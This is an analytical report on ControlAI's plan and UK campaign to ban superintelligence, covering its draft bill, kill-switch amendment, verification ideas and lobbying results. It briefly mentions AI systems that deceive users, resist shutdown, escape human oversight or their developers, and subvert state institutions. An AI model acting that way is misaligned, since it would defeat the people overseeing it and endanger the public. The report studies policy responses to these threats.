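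ControlAI anticipated this. Miotti called compute "just one proxy" for intelligence and proposed a second trigger. If an AI outperformed human remote workers on the same tasks, the law would treat it as having crossed the compute threshold. This would catch a very efficient model, as well as one that gained its ability from extra computing after training, while it answered questions. But testers can compare a model with remote workers only once it exists, so the bans on self-improvement and breakout would have to provide most of the protection in the later years of Phase 0.

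### Keeping a ban in place across borders

Phase 1 borrows heavily from nuclear arms control. An International AI Safety Commission, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would monitor stocks of computing power and check that countries enforced the Phase 0 conditions. Developers could not publish the most powerful models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone could then run the models. A shared laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would do work that private companies could not and pass on the results to member countries once it had proved them safe.

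GUARD is also the main incentive for countries to join. The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked what a country such as Nigeria would receive, since discoveries useful for medicine may also be useful for weapons. Miotti agreed that misuse would remain a danger and that GUARD might have to release some work only to governments. Countries would therefore struggle to judge in advance what they would gain. Giftson T also concluded that states would need more incentives to sign.

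Miotti argued that inspectors could verify compliance because the data centers that train leading models are large and use a lot of electricity, and very few companies can make advanced chips. A limit on the size of each data center would let inspectors calculate breakout times without new technology. Later, the chips themselves could confirm that a training run had a valid license. Docker suggested that someone could cheat by spreading one run over a hundred sites. Miotti answered that slow connections between sites make this inefficient, and that other countries could sanction a government that tried it.

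As precedents for a system that could last 20 years, Miotti cited the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the rejection of human cloning. The last two are poor precedents. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after joining it. The United States has no federal law against human cloning. The nuclear precedent is much better. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* counts more than 50 years of international monitoring and over a dozen agreements that required verification. But North Korea still built a bomb, and enriching uranium, unlike developing AI, does not become six times easier every year.

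The plan also calls for national regulators independent of politicians, which China, as a one-party state, does not have. China does accept IAEA inspections at civilian nuclear sites, so outside inspection may be a more realistic demand. Miotti's strongest argument for seeking an agreement is that, if cooperation fails, a country determined to prevent superintelligence would have to force its rivals to stop, and some of those rivals have nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to negotiate, but it does not make agreement more likely.

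Phase 2 would use the time gained to develop a science of intelligence, beginning with reliable measurements, much as physics needed a way to measure temperature. Engineers could then calculate a system's capabilities before building it and keep them well below dangerous levels. They might also prove mathematically that critical parts would meet their specifications, as they already do for some helicopter software. Docker objected that inventors built steam engines before anyone had a full theory of them. Miotti replied that people can learn from one exploding factory or crashed plane, but not from a mistake that kills everyone. That is a reason to want a theory, but it doesn't explain why one should be expected within 20 years.

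### From a kill switch to a bill

ControlAI first tried to write part of this into British law in March 2026, working with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, would have let a minister order data centers in Britain to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. The 2024 plan had relied on developers and cloud companies to switch off a dangerous model when asked. A LessWrong reader had worried that they would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them money, and had suggested giving the regulator control of the shutdown instead.

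The amendment defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A minister could hardly test in advance whether a system can upend international stability, and a British shutdown would not stop a system that was also running abroad.

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill goes much further. ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that Sobel was due to present the bill on 8 September 2026 and that the government would not back it.

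The published text of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The text contains no compute threshold and no comparison with human intelligence. This largely meets the objection that nobody can define superintelligence before it exists, because Parliament would not have to agree on what intelligence is to decide what a machine must never be able to do to the state.

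But the definition is also too broad. It does not require the system to act on its own, although the bill requires this in its definitions of lesser abilities. A hacking program that a foreign spy could use to disable police networks might qualify, even if it could do nothing else. ControlAI could fix this by adding the word "independently", or by requiring the kind of general ability that it means by superintelligence elsewhere.

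The definition also raises a problem of timing, because testers cannot responsibly have an AI attack the army to find out whether it could win. To address this, ControlAI proposes regulating "precursors", which it divides into resources, skills and "accelerants".

The main resource is compute. The Home Secretary would designate important suppliers, who would have to record who uses their computing power, how much they use and, where known, for what. Every supplier, large or small, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law. The bill sets no cap on compute that better algorithms could make ineffective. Better algorithms would still make the monitoring less useful, because the bill gives priority to suppliers with a large share of national compute, and a dangerous project might need only a small share.

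The four skills are carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons or armed drones. Each counts only if the AI can do it with little real human direction. The Home Secretary would have to prescribe precautions, including filtering training data and not rewarding the relevant behavior, to keep AI systems from improving materially at these skills. The bill names only one accelerant, automated AI research and development, and bans it outright.

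### How much of today's AI the bill would stop

The bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, or to facilitate its development, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Facilitation includes any activity "designed to produce a material improvement" in one of the four skills. A British security company that trained a model to break into networks by itself, so that clients could fix the weaknesses, would apparently commit this offense, because good intentions are no defense. Following a voluntary code is no defense either, which reflects ControlAI's view of self-regulation.

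Present systems would therefore fall under the ban even if none met the definition of superintelligence. Labs want each new model to be better at programming, which often makes it better at hacking too. Under the bill, a court would presume a substantial risk whenever a developer's work had led to a material improvement in a precursor skill. It would then ask whether a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have gone ahead. For general-purpose models, this comes close to freezing dangerous abilities at their current level. That is a much larger step than the bill's title suggests, though someone who shares ControlAI's fears may find it sensible.

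The ban on automated research is broader than the 2024 plan because it covers AI that designs specialized chips, which Miotti had expressly left out. But it applies only if no person specified or approved the AI's goals and methods before each important stage. This leaves a large gap, since a lab could avoid the ban by paying someone to approve whatever the AI proposed. The gap may be an oversight, because the bill disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement in other provisions but not in this one.

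An individual who breaks the bill's main ban or its ban on automated research could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with a maximum of 3% for model developers under the EU AI Act. The court would also have to confiscate and normally destroy the models, code and hardware involved. The bill is also meant to impose a separate fine for ignoring the prescribed precautions, but the published draft mistakenly attaches it to a subsection that contains no offense, an error Parliament could easily correct.

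Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI without letting its developer watch, which would make it harder for a company to train the model to pass. The Home Secretary could suspend dangerous work and could issue proportionate emergency directions for up to six months at a time, even to a company that had obeyed the law. The bill lets the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority but does not require it, whereas the 2025 briefing would have made Britain's AI Security Institute an independent regulator. An American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would create a specialist agency with a board of outside experts, according to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. Such an agency seems better suited to judging whether a model's skills have improved "materially".

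ControlAI kept the ban on AI that improves AI, the tracking of computing power and the goal of an international agreement. It dropped the licenses and the numerical thresholds. Breakout is no longer a separate prohibition, though breaking into outside networks counts as a cyberattack skill. ControlAI also dropped GUARD, the research program of Phase 2 and the 20-year period. The ban has no end date and no procedure for lifting it if scientists learn to control superintelligence. A later Parliament could repeal the law, but companies would have no standard to work toward.

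### What a British ban could do on its own

The bill applies only to activities in the United Kingdom, so a company could respond by leaving. But the law would apply if a substantial part of the technical or organizational work took place in Britain. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could not avoid the law just by training its models in American data centers. It would also have to move many of its researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which do most of their work in the United States, could continue there much as before.

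ControlAI calls a domestic ban "a first step toward an international agreement". The bill would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban with inspections and enforcement, hold a ministerial meeting with other countries every six months, and report to Parliament on progress each year. The government would also have to prepare for the possibility that someone builds superintelligence abroad, and rehearse its plans twice a year.

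These duties would keep ministers' attention on the subject, but no law can guarantee that a negotiation succeeds. The bill specifically requires talks only with Britain's Five Eyes intelligence partners, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It leaves talks with China to the Home Secretary's discretion, although no worldwide ban could work without China. Sobel conceded in PoliticsHome that the bill "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement" but argued that it would force the government to face the threat. He wanted Britain to make AI safety and regulation part of its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes China.

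## The campaign to win over UK parliamentarians

ControlAI began briefing British politicians in September 2024, two years before Sobel introduced the bill. In March 2025 it launched the strategy behind this work as the Direct Institutional Plan (DIP). Under the plan, staff draft concrete policies, explain the danger of superintelligence to everyone with a role in making law, and ask each person to take a public stance. The plan covers ministers, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups. In the UK, the most visible work has been with members of Parliament (MPs), members of the House of Lords (peers) and members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

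Staff first write to politicians they have never met. They brief those who agree to a meeting and then ask them to sign a short campaign statement. They encourage signatories to speak out in their own words and, finally, to act in Parliament, for example by calling a debate or proposing a law.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Its signatories welcome specialized AI, such as systems for science and medicine, but warn that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." They say Britain can get the benefits and limit the risks if the government keeps its promise of "binding regulation" for the most powerful AI.

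The promise comes from the Labour Party's election manifesto, which Sobel quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). Labour had pledged binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but more than a year after taking office it had not introduced a bill. A Labour MP could therefore sign just to press the government to keep its promise. The statement does not call for a ban, and its sentence on extinction only reports what others have said.

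ControlAI treated the signature as a first step. Leticia García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the aim was to make the problem common knowledge, so that lawmakers would know about it and know that their colleagues did too. An MP who privately worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of looking eccentric, and a public list of colleagues makes it safer to speak. Once parliamentarians understood the issue, she and her colleagues then argued for prohibition.

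### What the briefings taught ControlAI

García Martínez held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, 126 with politicians and 14 with only their staff. MPs made up 42% of this sample, or about 59 MPs (9% of the House of Commons). Peers made up 35% and members of devolved legislatures 22%.

García Martínez had expected reactions to differ by party, but found that a politician's background mattered more. Politicians were more receptive if they had studied computer science, had worked on environmental problems that countries must solve together, or had a child in the technology industry. Many were surprised to learn that an AI can deceive its users or resist being shut down without an engineer having programmed it to. After one interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?", García Martínez began suggesting practical steps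 earlier in conversations.

Several MPs and aides warned at the start that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and more than 100 politicians signed. This result is useful to other campaigners, but it would be stronger if the statement asked signatories to assert the risk themselves.

About half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting, according to an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The rate would probably be lower across Parliament, because politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are likely to be more open to the argument than those who do not.

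ControlAI hopes that, through common knowledge, each signature will make the next one easier to get, and at first it did. García Martínez recalls that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. Growth was then steady until the list reached 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing colleagues. ControlAI had more than 20 supporters by May 2025, 100 in December and 125 on 5 May 2026.

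ControlAI gained roughly 11 new supporters a month from May to December 2025, but only about five a month after that. Sobel still put the number at "over 125" in PoliticsHome when he announced the bill. Growth may have slowed because ControlAI had already signed up most of the receptive politicians, or because its staff had turned to the amendment and the bill.

### How the campaign compares with others

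The assessment ranks ControlAI's outreach among the fastest and most efficient campaigns of its kind in recent British politics. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on the draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism.

ControlAI's campaign was compared with eight others, most of them about the climate. Several are hard to compare with it directly. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors, and Results UK, an advocacy charity, counted members of parliamentary groups built up over 40 years. The Conservative Environment Network and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group organized within a single party.

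The other three collected support from members of the Westminster Parliament. Zero Hour campaigns for a Climate and Nature Bill, the People's Pledge sought a referendum on leaving the European Union, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask called for a law to cut carbon emissions. The annual averages below are calculated from the assessment's figures.

| Campaign and supporters counted | Number | Period | Average per year |
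|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, MPs and peers | 93 | 16 months | 70 |
| ControlAI, MPs only | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour, MPs and peers | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Zero Hour, MPs only | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge, MPs | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Big Ask, MPs | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI's rate of 94 a year depends on two generous choices. The assessment counts from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September lowers the rate to about 79 a year, below that of the People's Pledge. The total also includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, whom the other three campaigns did not count. Among MPs alone, ControlAI has recruited no faster than Zero Hour's long-run average, and Zero Hour may well have been faster in its early years.

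ControlAI had a harder subject than Zero Hour or the People's Pledge. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour started, and many Conservative MPs already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began. The assessment found only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI began. ControlAI also had no contacts in Parliament and only about three staff on this work. The Big Ask had 10 to 20 staff and got some 200,000 people to write to their MPs. It asked those MPs only to sign an early day motion, a low-stakes kind of parliamentary petition. ControlAI did very well for a small group with a strange message, though it was not clearly the fastest of these campaigns.

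The assessment goes much further in calling ControlAI one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. But it compares staff numbers rather than budgets, and it acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the signatures will change policy. By comparison, the Big Ask's supporters got the Climate Change Act in three and a half years.

ControlAI's supporters are also mostly outside government, while ministers control most of Parliament's time and can block a bill that many backbenchers support. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the science and technology department, more than the 28 held by all non-industry groups combined. They note that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and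 does not prove undue influence.

### The debates and the amendment

In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a signatory, repeated ControlAI's demands by urging the government to recognize the extinction threat publicly, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). On 29 January another signatory, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI "for the support it is giving me", as Parallel Parliament records. His acknowledgement is the clearest evidence that the campaign led to action in Parliament.

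Ministers conceded little. On 26 January, a minister told peers that the government did "not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions", in an exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament. A week later, Lord Leong, speaking for the government, listed the international bodies through which Britain was already promoting AI safety standards.

Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, proposed the "kill switch" amendment on 18 March. MPs debated it on 16 June as new clause 12, one of many proposed changes listed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They voted on three of the others that day, but TheyWorkForYou's *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)* (2026), which also covers decisions made without a vote, lists no decision on new clause 12. The Commons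 therefore passed the cyber bill without it. The two houses were still settling other changes to the bill in early December.

### Sobel's bill and the letter

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Sobel called superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and told MPs that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the EU. The Commons gave leave to bring in the bill, which allowed it to go forward but did not commit MPs to supporting it.

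Private members' bills, which come from MPs outside the government, rarely become law. The Commons normally sets aside only 13 Fridays a session for them, and MPs who win a ballot get priority. Debate on the first few bills usually fills the day. When time runs out, a clerk reads the titles of the rest, and a single MP can stop any of them by calling "Object".

Zero Hour's experience shows that a long list of supporters helps little at that point. In 2025, MPs objected to its Climate and Nature Bill, and the debate was moved to a Friday in May 2026, according to Westminster Brief. Zero Hour had already spent years gathering support by then. It has since counted 192 MPs as supporters, about four times as many as ControlAI.

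Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on 13 November, but did not get one. The agenda for that day in UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 private members' bills, 13 of them from one Conservative MP, but not Sobel's. MPs often move a bill to a later date when they think it has no chance of being debated that day, and that may have happened here. If the bill had stayed on the agenda, it would probably have been far behind bills on housing, cancer and gambling.

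More than 70 MPs and peers gave more direct support to a ban on 11 September, when they signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

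The 125 signatures for ControlAI's statement are not directly comparable with the 70 for its stronger request, because only the first figure includes devolved members. The fairer comparison is with the 93 MPs and peers who had signed the statement by May. The two groups also only partly overlap. Butler and the Labour MP John McDonnell signed both texts, but the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin signed the letter and is not on ControlAI's list of supporters for the statement. Still, more than 70 signatures for a ban suggests that many of ControlAI's supporters wanted more than the regulation Labour had promised.

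### The government's response

The government told reporters that the bill was not the right approach. It was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, according to Figueiredo, but did not commit to a law. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, a minister had pointed to a planned "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By October, ministers were struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

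In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a select committee of MPs that scrutinizes a government department, was more specific. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's approach. Among the missing measures are legal powers to inspect models, controls on training and a "power to stop". These are close to the binding regulation in ControlAI's statement and also address the group's complaint that rules on release come too late. Only one of the committee's 11 members, Chris Bloore, had signed the statement, which is not enough evidence to credit ControlAI with the report.

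Burnham set out a position on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which consists of senior MPs who chair other committees. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham warned that AI was advancing toward systems that could build themselves without human control, and that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". Burnham wants G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

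- People can tell when an AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The same day, at his request, the government's AI Security Institute published a letter warning that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

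Much of this matches ControlAI's diagnosis. ControlAI's bill would ban AI that improves AI without human direction, and the institute's letter supports the premise that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. Burnham also wants an international agreement and plans to seek it through the G20, as requested in the September letter.

But Burnham only asked AI developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, both of which they could refuse. He did not propose a ban, a licensing system or penalties. He promised to pass the cyber bill, but the Commons had not included Sobel's kill switch in it. His central principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". That would rule out building a superintelligence if ControlAI is right that no one can control one, but Burnham has not drawn that conclusion.

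Little evidence connects Burnham's position to the campaign. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May 2026. Eleven days after the letter, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Burnham would use the presidency to broker an agreement on AI. However, the November announcement attributes his position to talks with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI labs, and does not mention ControlAI. Burnham also had more immediate reasons to act, including a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions department that he thought AI had assisted. ControlAI may have made it easier for parliamentarians to discuss losing control of AI, but its influence is hard to separate from the effect of AI agents escaping from their developers that summer.

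### The same method abroad

ControlAI is using the same approach in Canada, Germany and the United States. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and lgonza and the co-author credit that work with several hearings on superintelligence and a new campaign to prohibit it. In the United States, little more than one full-time employee met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 congressional offices in a similar period. The assessment mentions meetings in Germany but gives no figures. ControlAI says it is working with foreign legislators on bans like the one it drafted for Sobel. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The bill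 shares ControlAI's main aim, but that is not evidence that ControlAI's briefings produced it. Out-Law judged the bill unlikely to get far because Congress has a Republican majority and the Trump administration supports AI development.
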